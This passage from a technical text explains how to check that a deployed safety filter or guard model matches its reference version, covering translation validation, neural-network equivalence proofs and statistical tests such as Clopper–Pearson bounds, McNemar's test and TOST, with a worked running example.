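Supporters of the voting method, including Algirdas Avižienis, replied that the experiment's development process was too informal to represent serious engineering. Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never called the method useless. In 1997, Les Hatton used their results to argue that a vote among three versions would still fail much less often than a typical single version. So a second version catches many errors, but fewer than it would if the versions failed independently.

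This is a serious objection to using agreement as evidence that a filter is *correct*. The two versions of a filter are even less independent than Knight and Leveson's programs, because one is a copy of the other, including its mistakes. Cedar's developers address correctness separately by proving properties of the Lean model. For a learned filter, evidence of correctness has to come from the original evaluation on labelled messages.

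Errors that both versions share don't weaken a claim of equivalence. Equivalence means only that the deployed version behaves like the reference version, and it does when both make the same error.

Errors in the test program can make the two versions look equivalent when they are not. For example, if the program cleans up the text before passing it to both versions, it can remove the characters that they handle differently. Before trusting a result that shows no differences, the team should put a known fault into the deployed version and check that the test finds it.

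### Sorting the differences in the running example

The deployed version in the running example had 40 missed blocks and 40 new blocks on 10,000 messages. Suppose the team reruns these 80 messages, finds the first stage where the two versions differ on each one, and gets the following result.

| What the team finds | First stage that differs | Missed blocks | New blocks | Class | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
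| Card numbers followed by a line break | Rules | 9 | 0 | Fault | Change `$` to `\n?$` in the Rust rule |
| Long Bangla messages cut short | Normalisation | 6 | 0 | Fault | Count characters instead of bytes |
| No score within the time limit | Score | 5 | 0 | Fault | Add capacity, or block when no score arrives |
| The Bangla word বোমা as a whole word | Rules | 0 | 8 | Fault in the reference version | Correct the reference version and evaluate it again |
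| Terms added to the word list during the rewrite | Rules | 0 | 12 | Intended change | Add them to the reference version and evaluate it again |
| Small margin, same verdict in every run | Score | 17 | 17 | Rounding | Count against the tolerance |
| Small margin, verdict varies between runs | Score | 3 | 3 | Noise | Compare with the noise floor |

After these changes, about 20 missed blocks remain, and the missed-block rate falls from 8% to about 4%. If the tolerance is 3%, the deployed version still fails. The team could then lower the deployed version's threshold slightly, or send messages with small margins to the reference version.

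## Translation validation and equivalence proofs

The repaired Rust rule for card numbers, `^\d{16}\n?$`, could pass a million tests and still differ from the Python rule on an untested message. A proof can sometimes rule this out. *Translation validation* means proving, for one particular conversion, that its output behaves like its input.

### One conversion at a time

The idea comes from work on compilers, the programs that translate source code into another language, usually machine instructions. One way to make a compiler trustworthy is to prove once that it translates every program correctly. CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with such a proof, which covers floating-point arithmetic, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). But the proof takes a lot of work, and even a minor change to the compiler means redoing part of it.

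Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman worried that having to prove a compiler correct would discourage people from improving it. In *Translation Validation* (1998), they proposed checking the compiler's output after every run instead. An analyzer compares the source program with the translated one. If the two correspond, it writes a detailed proof, which a second, much simpler program checks. If they don't, it produces a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently. A mistake in the analyzer does little harm, because the simple checker should reject a bad proof.

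Pnueli and colleagues tried translation validation on a translation from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, to C. Their example program counts down from a number and then reads a new one. SIGNAL treats each step of the countdown as a single event, while the C code takes several instructions, and its variables don't match SIGNAL's partway through a step. The proof therefore compares the two programs at only one point in the C program's loop.

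Translation validation is a general idea, but the tool has to suit the translator. Pnueli and colleagues' tool could run automatically because the SIGNAL compiler always lays out its C code in the same way, and they expected each new compiler to need a tailored version. A developer or language model rewriting a filter follows no fixed layout, so the team may first have to work out how the two versions correspond.

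### Asking a solver for a difference

Automatic checkers usually rely on a *solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. To compare two functions *f* and *g*, the checker asks the solver for an input on which they differ:

$$\exists x:\; f(x) \neq g(x).$$

For the first Rust port of the card-number rule, the solver could return sixteen digits followed by a line break as a message that the two versions treat differently. For the repaired rule, it should find no such message, provided that both languages use the same Unicode table of digits.

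**No differing input exists.** This answer is a proof that covers every input in the query, including ones nobody thought of. However, it applies only to the team's description of the two programs, so if the team described Python's `$` incorrectly, the proof is about a different rule from the one in use. The proof also covers only the question asked. The two card-number rules match the same messages, but the Rust match includes the final line break and the Python match doesn't, so a filter that blanks out card numbers would delete the line break in Rust and keep it in Python.

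When the solver finds an input with a predicted difference between the two filters, the team should run that input through the actual deployed and reference versions. If their outputs differ, the input becomes a permanent test. If the outputs agree, the description of the filters that the solver used was wrong or too coarse.

If the equivalence check times out, it provides no evidence either way. The two functions may be equivalent or may differ on ordinary messages, so the team should treat them as untested.

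Equivalence is easier to check when a filter rule is a regular expression without back-references (which require a later piece of text to repeat an earlier one). Such an expression corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. An algorithm can determine whether two of these machines match exactly the same text, although large ones may take too long. The problem is undecidable for ordinary programs, so tools that compare them limit what they check.

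### Alive2 and ordinary compilers

The Rust compiler uses LLVM, a set of compiler components also used for C, C++ and Swift. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that compares each function before and after LLVM optimises it.

Alive2 checks for *refinement* instead of strict equivalence. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change what code means, but in allowed ways. For example, dividing by zero has no defined result in LLVM, so the optimised function may do anything in that case. When the original has a single well-defined result, the optimised function must return the same result.

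Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests and reported 47 new bugs. In one, LLVM had removed an instruction that added +0.0 to a floating-point number. Floating-point numbers include both a positive and a negative zero, and adding +0.0 turns −0.0 into +0.0, so removing the instruction can change the result. A filter that only checks whether a number is at least zero would still give the same verdict for either zero.

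They also ran Alive2 while compiling several applications. For the database program SQLite, LLVM had changed about 12,200 functions or intermediate versions of functions.

| Result for SQLite | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 2,314 |
| Difference found | 38 |
| Timed out after one minute | 2,102 |
| Ran out of memory | 100 |
| Used a feature that Alive2 did not support | 7,543 |

Only 19% of the comparisons ended in a proof. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs across the applications by less than 5%. These figures are from 2021, and many of the missing features could be added with engineering work.

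Alive2 also checks loops only up to a set number of repetitions. In a test on 36 known LLVM bugs, it found 29, and one of the seven it missed appeared only after about 65,000 repetitions. This limit matters for a filter because text-handling code often loops over each character. A check of the first 64 repetitions would miss a fault that cuts off Bangla messages after 1,000 characters.

The solver can be wrong too. While developing Alive2, the researchers found six bugs that could make their solver, Z3, give a wrong answer. Pnueli and colleagues' separate proof checker guards against this kind of mistake.

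*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Trivet, a tool that combines a language model with the Lean proof checker. Trivet breaks each comparison into small steps, proves the routine ones automatically and uses the model to prove the rest. Lean then checks the whole proof, so a mistake by the model wastes time but doesn't lead to a false result. In tests on LLVM changes, Trivet proved all 74 correct ones, including 10 on which Alive2 had timed out, and found counterexamples for 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. For some simple kinds of loop, its proofs cover any number of repetitions. Floating-point arithmetic is left to future work.

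### A threshold test that fails in 32-bit arithmetic

Suppose that the reference version applies a sigmoid to the log-odds *x* and blocks the message if

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} \ge 0.5.$$

A developer might replace this test with *x* ≥ 0, which avoids computing an exponential. For real numbers, the two tests are equivalent because the sigmoid is 0.5 at zero and rises with *x*.

The two versions are not equivalent in FP32. When *x* = −0.000000001, the exact value of *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> is about 1.000000001, but the next FP32 number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the result rounds to 1. The sigmoid is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the reference version blocks the message, while the deployed version allows it because *x* is below zero.

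If the software rounds each operation to the nearest FP32 number, this happens for every *x* between about −0.00000018 and zero. At the running example's density of 500 messages per unit of log-odds, that range contains about one message in 100 million. If the reference version rounded every step to BF16 instead, the range would begin at about −0.012. The decision would then change for about 6 of the 10,000 messages, and each change would be a missed block.

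A proof about real numbers therefore doesn't always hold for the program that runs. In this case the team doesn't need a solver, since FP32 has only about 4.3 billion bit patterns. A computer that tests 100 million values per second can try them all in 43 seconds, which is as good as a proof. Whole messages can't be compared this way, because with Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are roughly 10<sup>51</sup> sequences of just ten tokens.

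### Machine-learning compilers

Machine-learning compilers rearrange a model's operations to make them faster, for example by merging several steps into one. Many of these compilers use a framework called MLIR. *TorchProbe* (2023) describes MLIR-TV, a tool that uses a solver to check that code compiled through MLIR behaves like its source.

Exact floating-point reasoning is slow because the solver has to represent the rounding of every operation, and one output of a matrix multiplication can involve thousands of operations. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, MLIR-TV therefore over-approximates floating-point arithmetic. The solver checks every behavior that actual floating-point arithmetic allows, along with some that it doesn't. If the two programs agree in all these cases, they also agree in actual floating-point arithmetic, but a difference the solver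 finds may be one that could never occur.

TensorRight, published in 2025, checks rewriting rules instead of individual compilations. It proved 115 of 175 rules from XLA, Google's machine-learning compiler, correct for arrays of any size. It treats fractional values as real numbers, so it can accept a rule that changes the order of additions. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 and 256 + (1 + 1) give different results.

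Real-number proofs can still detect a wrong formula. A solver would quickly find a difference between √(*v* + ε) and √*v* + ε, which Pham and colleagues found had been confused in batch normalisation. The method also works for very large models. In 2025, researchers used TrainVerify to prove that plans for splitting the training of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model across many GPUs were mathematically equivalent to the unsplit model. Such a proof rules out mistakes like omitting a partial sum, but the split model may still round differently.

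Proving that outputs are identical bit for bit requires control over rounding. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes making the compiler fix the order of additions and then checking the resulting code without running it. This can make two runs of the same model match. Approximate operations are a separate problem. The fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens would not be equivalent to an exact search even without the compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025.

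### Two networks with different weights

For models with different weights, researchers use two main definitions of equivalence. Let *X* be the set of inputs that a proof should cover. Two networks *f*₁ and *f*₂ are *ε-equivalent* on *X* if their outputs always differ by less than ε:

$$\lVert f_1(x)-f_2(x)\rVert < \varepsilon \quad\text{for all } x\in X.$$

Two models are *top-1 equivalent* on a set of inputs *X* if they give the highest score to the same class for every input in *X*. For a guard model that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" with a threshold of 0.5, top-1 equivalence means that both versions give the same verdicts on *X*.

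Both properties are hard to prove. Most of this research concerns ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding top-1 equivalence for these networks is coNP-complete. Earlier work had shown the same for ε-equivalence. No known algorithm solves every case of either problem in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

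#### Bounding the difference layer by layer

The simplest approach is to work out the range of each network's outputs separately and then compare the ranges. This gives very loose bounds because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, two tools that Paulsen and colleagues published in 2020, instead follow the difference between the networks from layer to layer. If the two networks have weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ in some layer and receive the values *y*₁ and *y*₂ from the layer before, the difference after the multiplication is

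$$W_1y_1-W_2y_2 = W_1(y_1-y_2)+(W_1-W_2)\,y_2.$$

The first term is the difference carried forward from earlier layers, and the second is the difference from the current layer's rounding. Any constants the layer adds contribute their own difference.

Suppose each network has two layers with one unit each. The original weights are 0.34 and −0.18, the rounded weights are 0.30 and −0.20, and the input *x* lies between 0 and 2. ReLU follows only the first layer and changes nothing, since that layer's output is never negative.

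| Method | Bounds on the final difference |
|---|---|
| Work out each network's range separately | −0.122 to 0.120 |
| Follow the range of the difference | −0.0144 to 0.0120 |
| Follow the difference as a formula in *x* | −0.0024 to 0 |

The formula in the last row, −0.0012*x*, is exact. Only the formula shows that the two layers' errors nearly cancel, because it expresses both errors in terms of the same *x*.

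In larger networks, some units output zero for part of the input range and a positive number for the rest. The difference then no longer follows a single straight line, so the tools have to use looser bounds. NeuroDiff's main improvement was to tighten these bounds. VeryDiff, the tool from Teuber and colleagues, uses zonotopes, which represent each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the example, *x* would be 1 + *u*, and both networks would use the same *u*. When the bounds are too loose for a proof, VeryDiff splits the input range in half and tries each half separately. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) also starts with a quick check based on zonotopes, but can switch to a slower, more precise representation if that check fails.

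#### Verdicts far from the threshold

A bound on the difference between two networks' outputs guarantees the same verdict only for inputs with large enough margins. VeryDiff's method for bounding differences therefore didn't help with ordinary top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues also point out that top-1 equivalence usually can't hold over a large range of inputs, because compressing a network changes some of its decisions.

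They propose a weaker property, *δ-top-1 equivalence*. The second network has to choose the same class only where the reference network gives its own choice a probability of at least δ. They turn this into a condition on the outputs. The reference network's highest output must exceed each of the others by at least

$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

For a guard model with a threshold of 0.5, this is a minimum margin. With δ = 0.9, the margin must be at least 2.2 in either direction, so the proof would just cover the harmless laptop message. A team could prove agreement on messages far from the threshold and send the rest to the reference version.

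VeryDiff certified 327% more of the test queries than the general verifier α,β-CROWN. On pruned networks that identify sprays of particles at CERN, the European physics laboratory, it was typically more than 300 times as fast.

#### From small networks to guard models

These tools work on networks much smaller than a guard model. ReluDiff's tests included aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units, and networks of up to about 4,000 units that recognise handwritten digits. For the digits, the proofs covered small sets of images around a given one, such as those where a few chosen pixels could take any value. An 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 459,000 units in its feed-forward layers alone, and it computes all of them for each token.

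Apart from size, another problem is that ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff assume piecewise-linear networks, whereas a transformer's attention step multiplies values that all depend on the input, then applies softmax. Text also has no natural equivalent of a small change in pixel brightness. Replacing one word makes the model's input jump to a different point, and a region large enough to include both words also contains many points that correspond to no text.

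Suppose a unit in one layer adds 4,096 inputs, each between −1 and 1, after multiplying them by 8-bit weights with a scale of 0.005. Rounding to the nearest value changes each weight by about 0.00125 on average. If every input were 1 or −1 and its sign matched the sign of its weight's error, the sum would change by about 5. If the signs were random, it would typically change by about 0.09. A proof that covers the whole input region has to allow for a change of 5, even if no message could ever cause it.

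QEBVerif can prove bounds on the difference between a quantized network and the original, but its published tests also used small networks. No published tool seems able to prove a useful bound for a quantized guard model with billions of weights.

In the running example, a proof of identical verdicts is impossible because the test of 10,000 messages found 34 steady disagreements caused by rounding. At best, a proof could bound the difference between the scores or establish identical verdicts only for messages with large margins.

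### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs about ordinary code are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, reports that the libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing software with automatically generated inputs.

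The researchers turned existing test programs into formal statements, which Claude then proved for every input up to 64 megabytes. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical proof size of 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. By comparison, experts spent 20 person-years on the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

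Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. One of them caused libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, to write past the end of a buffer on certain inputs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that test programs never crash, misuse memory or fail one of their own built-in checks. The proofs apply to compiled machine code, so a compiler fault can't undermine them. But they cover only 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls a library, and they assume a simplified model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

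Proving these properties does not show that a filter is equivalent to its prototype. A filter that allowed every message could satisfy all of them, and a tokenizer can produce the wrong tokens without ever crashing. Such proofs would still help a filter that fails open, because each crash they rule out is one less way for a message to get through unchecked.

Two smaller results from the same project come closer to equivalence. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, and a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves.

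The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the about 850 programs that behaved differently were all known edge cases. So a proof against a description of Python did not guarantee a perfect match with Python itself. Amazon's team tests its Rust code against Cedar's Lean model partly because a description and a working program can differ.

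Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the program. They work for a company that sells verification, but the interpreter supports their point. Choosing what to prove is easier for a filter team, because "gives the same result as the reference version" is much easier to write down than "blocks harmful messages". The team still needs an accurate description of the Python libraries that the reference version uses.

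### Proofs and tests for the running example

| Part of the filter | What the team can prove now | What still needs tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The same messages match, for rules without back-references | Whether the solver's description fits each regex engine |
| Upper and lower case, digits | Each character gives the same result, by trying all 1,112,064 that Unicode allows | Steps that depend on neighbouring characters |
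| Template and length limits | The same text comes out for messages of any length | Which messages the service puts into the template |
| Tokenizer | The same tokens come out, but at a much higher cost | In practice, usually the whole stage |
| Stored weights | Each 8-bit weight is the correct rounding of its original | What the rounding does to verdicts |
| Model operations | Both versions use the same formula for real numbers | Rounding, batches and hardware |
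| Threshold | The same result for every FP32 value | Whether the service loads the right threshold |
| Action | An error never leads to "allow", if the code is meant to fail closed | Heavy traffic, time limits and routing |

Checking the stored weights is the simplest form of translation validation. If the conversion rounds to the nearest value, a short program can read both files and confirm that no weight has moved by more than half its scale. An ordinary computer can check a model with 8 billion weights in minutes. This would catch a wrong scale, a damaged file or a layer that the converter skipped. GPTQ deliberately moves some weights further than this, so it needs a different check.

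For text handling, sharing one implementation usually takes less work than proving two equivalent. Proofs make more sense for parts such as rules and length limits, where the team has to keep separate versions and an attacker could exploit a single difference. The team should still keep its tests, which can reveal a mistake in the description that the proof relies on.

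## How many tests justify a claim of equivalence

Nobody can yet prove that a quantized guard model gives the same verdicts as the original, so the team has to rely on tests for that part of the filter. A test covers only the messages in it, so the team needs a statistical bound to draw conclusions about the rest of the traffic. That bound depends on how many messages the team tested and how it chose them.

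### When the versions never disagree

Suppose that two versions of a filter disagree on a share *p* of all traffic. They agree on a randomly drawn message with probability 1 − *p*, and on *n* independently drawn messages with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the team finds no disagreement, it can rule out any rate that would have made this result very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

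For a rate of 1%, this gives 298.1, so the team needs 299 tests. For 0.1% it needs 2,995, and for 0.01% it needs 29,956. Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the team can use a shortcut called the *rule of three*. After *n* tests without a disagreement, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. If a copy disagrees with the reference version on 0.1% of messages or more, there is at most a 5% chance that 2,995 tests will find no disagreement. The 95% is not the probability that this particular copy disagrees on less than 0.1% of messages, which also depends on what the team knew beforehand.

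### When they sometimes disagree

If the team finds *k* disagreements, it can use the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the rate *p* at which a sample of *n* messages would contain *k* or fewer disagreements only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

With *k* = 0, this is the same equation as before. In the running example, the versions disagreed on 80 of 10,000 messages, so the observed rate is 0.8% and the upper bound is about 0.96%.

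A team can also decide before testing how many disagreements it will accept. The table gives the sample sizes.

| Rate to rule out | No disagreements accepted | At most one | At most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Using the smallest sample often means rejecting good copies. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1% and the copy's true disagreement rate is 0.02%. The copy has a 55% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a disagreement, and an 87% chance of completing 6,294 with at most two. With a noise floor of 0.3%, even a perfect copy would produce about nine disagreements in 2,995 tests, so the team would first have to raise the tolerance or reduce the noise.

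### Blocked messages need their own sample

Most traffic is harmless, so a random sample contains few of the messages that matter most. If the reference version blocks 1% of messages, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 blocks. Zero disagreements would show that the overall rate is below 0.1%. But for the missed-block rate, the sample size is only 30:

$$1-0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

The deployed version could therefore miss up to 9.5% of the messages that the reference version blocks. The two bounds are consistent, because 9.5% of 1% is about 0.1% of all messages.

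To rule out a missed-block rate of 1%, the team needs 299 messages that the reference version blocks, which it would find in about 30,000 ordinary messages. The reference version has to process all 30,000, but the deployed version only the 299. For a rate of 0.1%, the team would need about 300,000 ordinary messages. Labelled safety sets can supply more blocked messages, but then the bound applies to the kinds of harm in those sets, which may differ from the harm in real traffic.

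After the repairs in the running example, the deployed version still missed about 20 of 500 blocks, or 4%, with an upper bound of about 5.8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3% would require at most 8 misses in 500, or 1.6%. A copy whose true miss rate is only slightly below the tolerance will usually fail this test unless the sample is very large.

### Many categories and languages

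Small groups have the same problem. If a test contains 20 weapons requests that the reference version blocks, and the deployed version blocks all 20, the deployed version's missed-block rate for weapons could still be as high as 13.9%. A filter with 10 harm categories and 8 languages has 80 combinations. Ruling out a 1% missed-block rate in each combination would take at least 299 messages that the reference version blocks, or 23,920 in total, and some combinations may rarely occur in real traffic.

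Making 80 claims at once also affects the error rate, and the effect depends on how the team uses the results. If the team releases the filter only when all 80 combinations pass, it doesn't need to correct for the number of claims. If any combination has a rate of 1% or more, that combination has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all 80 pass is also at most 5%.

If the team instead releases the filter only for the combinations that pass, the team does need a correction, because about four could pass by luck if all 80 were bad. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 80. Each combination then needs 735 blocked messages without a miss, or 58,800 in total.

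Requiring 80 perfect results can also reject good copies. A copy that missed one block in 1,000 would pass each test of 299 blocks about 74% of the time but have almost no chance of passing all 80. A more practical plan is to set a strict limit for each category and each language separately, use larger samples that allow a few misses, and test the most dangerous combinations individually.

### Near-duplicates and reused tests

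All these bounds assume that the test messages are independent. If a team writes 300 requests and makes ten slightly different versions of each, it has 3,000 messages but may have much less evidence. When the ten versions always agree or disagree together, the effective sample size is 300, and zero disagreements rules out a rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. For partial dependence, a common approximation is

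$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(g-1)\rho},$$

where *g* is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 messages are worth about 545. The team can also avoid choosing a correlation by resampling whole groups when it computes the uncertainty. Shewale and colleagues did this for their maths problems, because several comparisons shared each problem.

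After a repair, the team needs to test the filter on new messages, because the repaired version will usually pass the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

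Even fresh messages don't solve the problem if the team keeps testing until the copy passes. Suppose the copy disagrees with the reference on 1% of messages and none of the team's repairs helps. It will pass a new set of 299 messages about 5% of the time, so its chance of passing at least once in 20 rounds is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The team should therefore reserve one set of messages for the final decision only, and collect a new one if the copy fails.

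### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Many teams compare two models by testing for a difference, and treat the models as equivalent if they find none. For paired yes-or-no results, the standard method is McNemar's test, published in 1947, which uses only the cases where the two versions disagree. Some disagreements are missed blocks, where the reference version blocks an input and the deployed version allows it. If disagreements are equally likely in either direction, the number of missed blocks should follow the same distribution as the number of heads from tossing a fair coin once per disagreement.

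A small test can easily fail to find a real difference. Suppose the reference version blocks 50 test messages, and the deployed version misses 4 of them and adds no new blocks. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all 4 would go in this direction with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. This is above 5%, so the difference is not statistically significant, although the deployed version has lost 8% of the blocks.

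In a large test, McNemar's test can also miss changes that balance out. With 40 missed blocks and 40 new ones, the p-value is 1, and it would still be 1 with 400 of each. The 1-billion-weight reward model that changed 4% of its decisions after quantization also had a p-value of 1.00.

McNemar's test is useful for detecting a decline. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used a one-sided version to compare general language models on up to 25,282 questions. Storing Llama 3.1 8B's intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits lowered its accuracy by only 0.79 points, but the test detected the decline (p = 0.000017). Rerunning the original model, or changing its hardware or engine, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of answers between right and wrong, and the test correctly found no decline.

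They also describe ways to combine results from several tests, which a filter team could use across groups such as languages or harm categories. Pooling all the disagreements is the most sensitive method when every group gets slightly worse. When only one group gets worse, it is better to take the largest standardised drop and calculate how often chance alone would produce one that large.

### Two one-sided tests

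To show that two versions are equivalent, the team has to start from the opposite assumption, that they differ by at least the tolerance, and reject it. *Two one-sided tests*, or TOST, do this. With Δ for the difference between the two block rates and *m* for the tolerance, *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the hypotheses in this form:

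$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge m \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: |\Delta| < m.$$

One test has to reject the possibility that the deployed version's block rate is lower by *m* or more, and the other that it is higher by *m* or more. At the 5% level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between −*m* and *m*. A small or noisy sample gives a wide interval, so it now makes equivalence harder to show, not easier.

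The required sample size depends on how often the versions disagree. If *p<sub>d</sub>* is the disagreement rate and the true difference in block rates is zero, the standard error of the measured difference is √(*p<sub>d</sub>*/*n*). The team then needs

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2})^2\,p_d}{m^2}.$$

Here α is the accepted risk of passing a bad copy, β is the accepted risk of failing a good one, and *z* is the corresponding point on the normal curve. Suppose that the versions disagree on 2% of messages, the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points, and the team wants 5% error and 90% power, meaning a 90% chance that a good copy passes. Both values of *z* are 1.645, so

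$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.645)^2\times 0.02}{0.005^2}\approx 8{,}700.$$

This calculation assumes that both versions judge the same messages. If the team gave each version a different sample and both blocked 5% of messages, it would need about 41,000 messages per version. If the true difference were 0.2 points instead of zero, the paired test would need about 19,000 messages, because the true difference would be closer to the tolerance limit.

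*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives tables of sample sizes for common benchmarks, based on how often compressed models were observed to disagree with their originals. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the table gives 2,164 questions for a tolerance of 2 points and a power of 80%. That figure is too low. The formula uses β where it should use β/2, because either of the two tests can fail when the true difference is zero. The actual power would be about 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 3,000 questions.

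Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a numerical tolerance stated in advance or with the individual answers a reader would need to check the claim.

As with the other limits, the team has to set this tolerance before testing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest tolerance each of its comparisons would pass, but only as upper bounds on the effects. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors with 530 cases per condition, only 3 of 15 comparisons passed at a tolerance of 5 points, while all 15 passed at 10. Anyone who chose the tolerance after seeing those results could report either outcome.

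### Passing TOST with many changed verdicts

Like McNemar's test, TOST on block rates can miss disagreements between the two versions, because missed blocks and new blocks cancel out. In the running example before repairs, the 90% interval for the difference in block rates is about −0.15 to 0.15 percentage points. The deployed version would pass at an equivalence margin of 0.5 points while letting through 40 of the 500 messages that the reference version blocks.

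The same thing happens with real models. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights and intermediate values in an 8-bit floating-point format. Its accuracy differed from the original's by 0.04 points, with a standard error of 0.19, so it would also pass TOST at 0.5 points. Yet 8.7% of its answers, about 2,200, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 compressed models had exactly the same accuracy as their originals, but 128 of those got a different set of questions right.

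TOST suits claims about totals, such as the claim that a published recall figure still holds for the deployed version. For a claim about individual verdicts, the team should use separate Clopper–Pearson bounds on the missed-block rate and the new-block rate.

### Eighteen pairs that could not pass

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026), published on the ChimeraForge website, reports that none of 18 comparisons between engine set-ups passed TOST with a margin of 3 percentage points. Banterhearts ran three chat models with 1 to 3 billion weights in four set-ups: Ollama with 4-bit weights, Ollama with 8-bit weights, and vLLM and TGI with 16-bit weights. Each model answered the same 468 safety prompts in every set-up, and the 18 comparisons cover the six possible pairs of set-ups for each model.

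The small samples are enough to explain this result. Banterhearts used an unpaired test, which ignores that every set-up received the same prompts. Even for the pair with the least variable scores, the 90% interval extends about 3.6 points to either side of the measured difference. An interval that wide cannot fit between −3 and 3, so every pair would have failed even with a measured difference of zero.

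After a correction for multiple comparisons, 5 of the 18 pairs of set-ups had significantly different safety scores. Llama 3.2 1B scored 87.6% under Ollama with 8-bit weights and 62.5% under TGI. The engine may not have caused this gap, because Ollama also used a different file format and probably a different prompt template. For the other 13 pairs, the tests established neither equivalence nor a difference.

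A paired test would have been much more informative. Across the three models, vLLM and TGI gave different results on 60 of 1,404 prompts, or 4.3%. If each model had a similar share of those disagreements, the paired interval would be about ±1.6 points. The measured differences were 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 points, so vLLM and TGI would probably have passed for all three models.

That still wouldn't justify the report's advice that vLLM and TGI are interchangeable for safety. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 57.5% of the jailbreak prompts under vLLM but only 45.8% under TGI, a gap of 14 prompts out of 120. Higher scores on other tests offset most of this gap in TGI's average. The 120 prompts were 30 requests in four versions each, so they provide less evidence than 120 independent prompts would.

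Banterhearts' *Phase 4 Decision Whitepaper* (2026) cites the 18 failures to support a policy of repeating the full safety evaluation after every engine change. The policy is sensible, but the five significant differences are much better evidence for it.

*Technical Report 149* (Kadadekar, 2026), a later report from the same project, used a paired design and got the opposite result. It compared storing a chat model's intermediate results in 16 bits with storing them in 8. All 12 combinations of model and test passed at 3 points, with 100 to 403 prompts each.

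Some of those passes are weaker evidence than they appear. In seven of the 12 combinations, the two versions never disagreed, and Kadadekar reports a confidence interval of zero to zero. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results and so can't produce a disagreement if they contain none. With no disagreements in 100 prompts, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.95%, just inside the tolerance. But Kadadekar uses a stricter two-sided 95% interval, and its exact upper bound would be 3.6%, which fails. In six of the seven combinations, the models refused every prompt under both settings, so those tests provide little evidence about requests that a model only just refuses.

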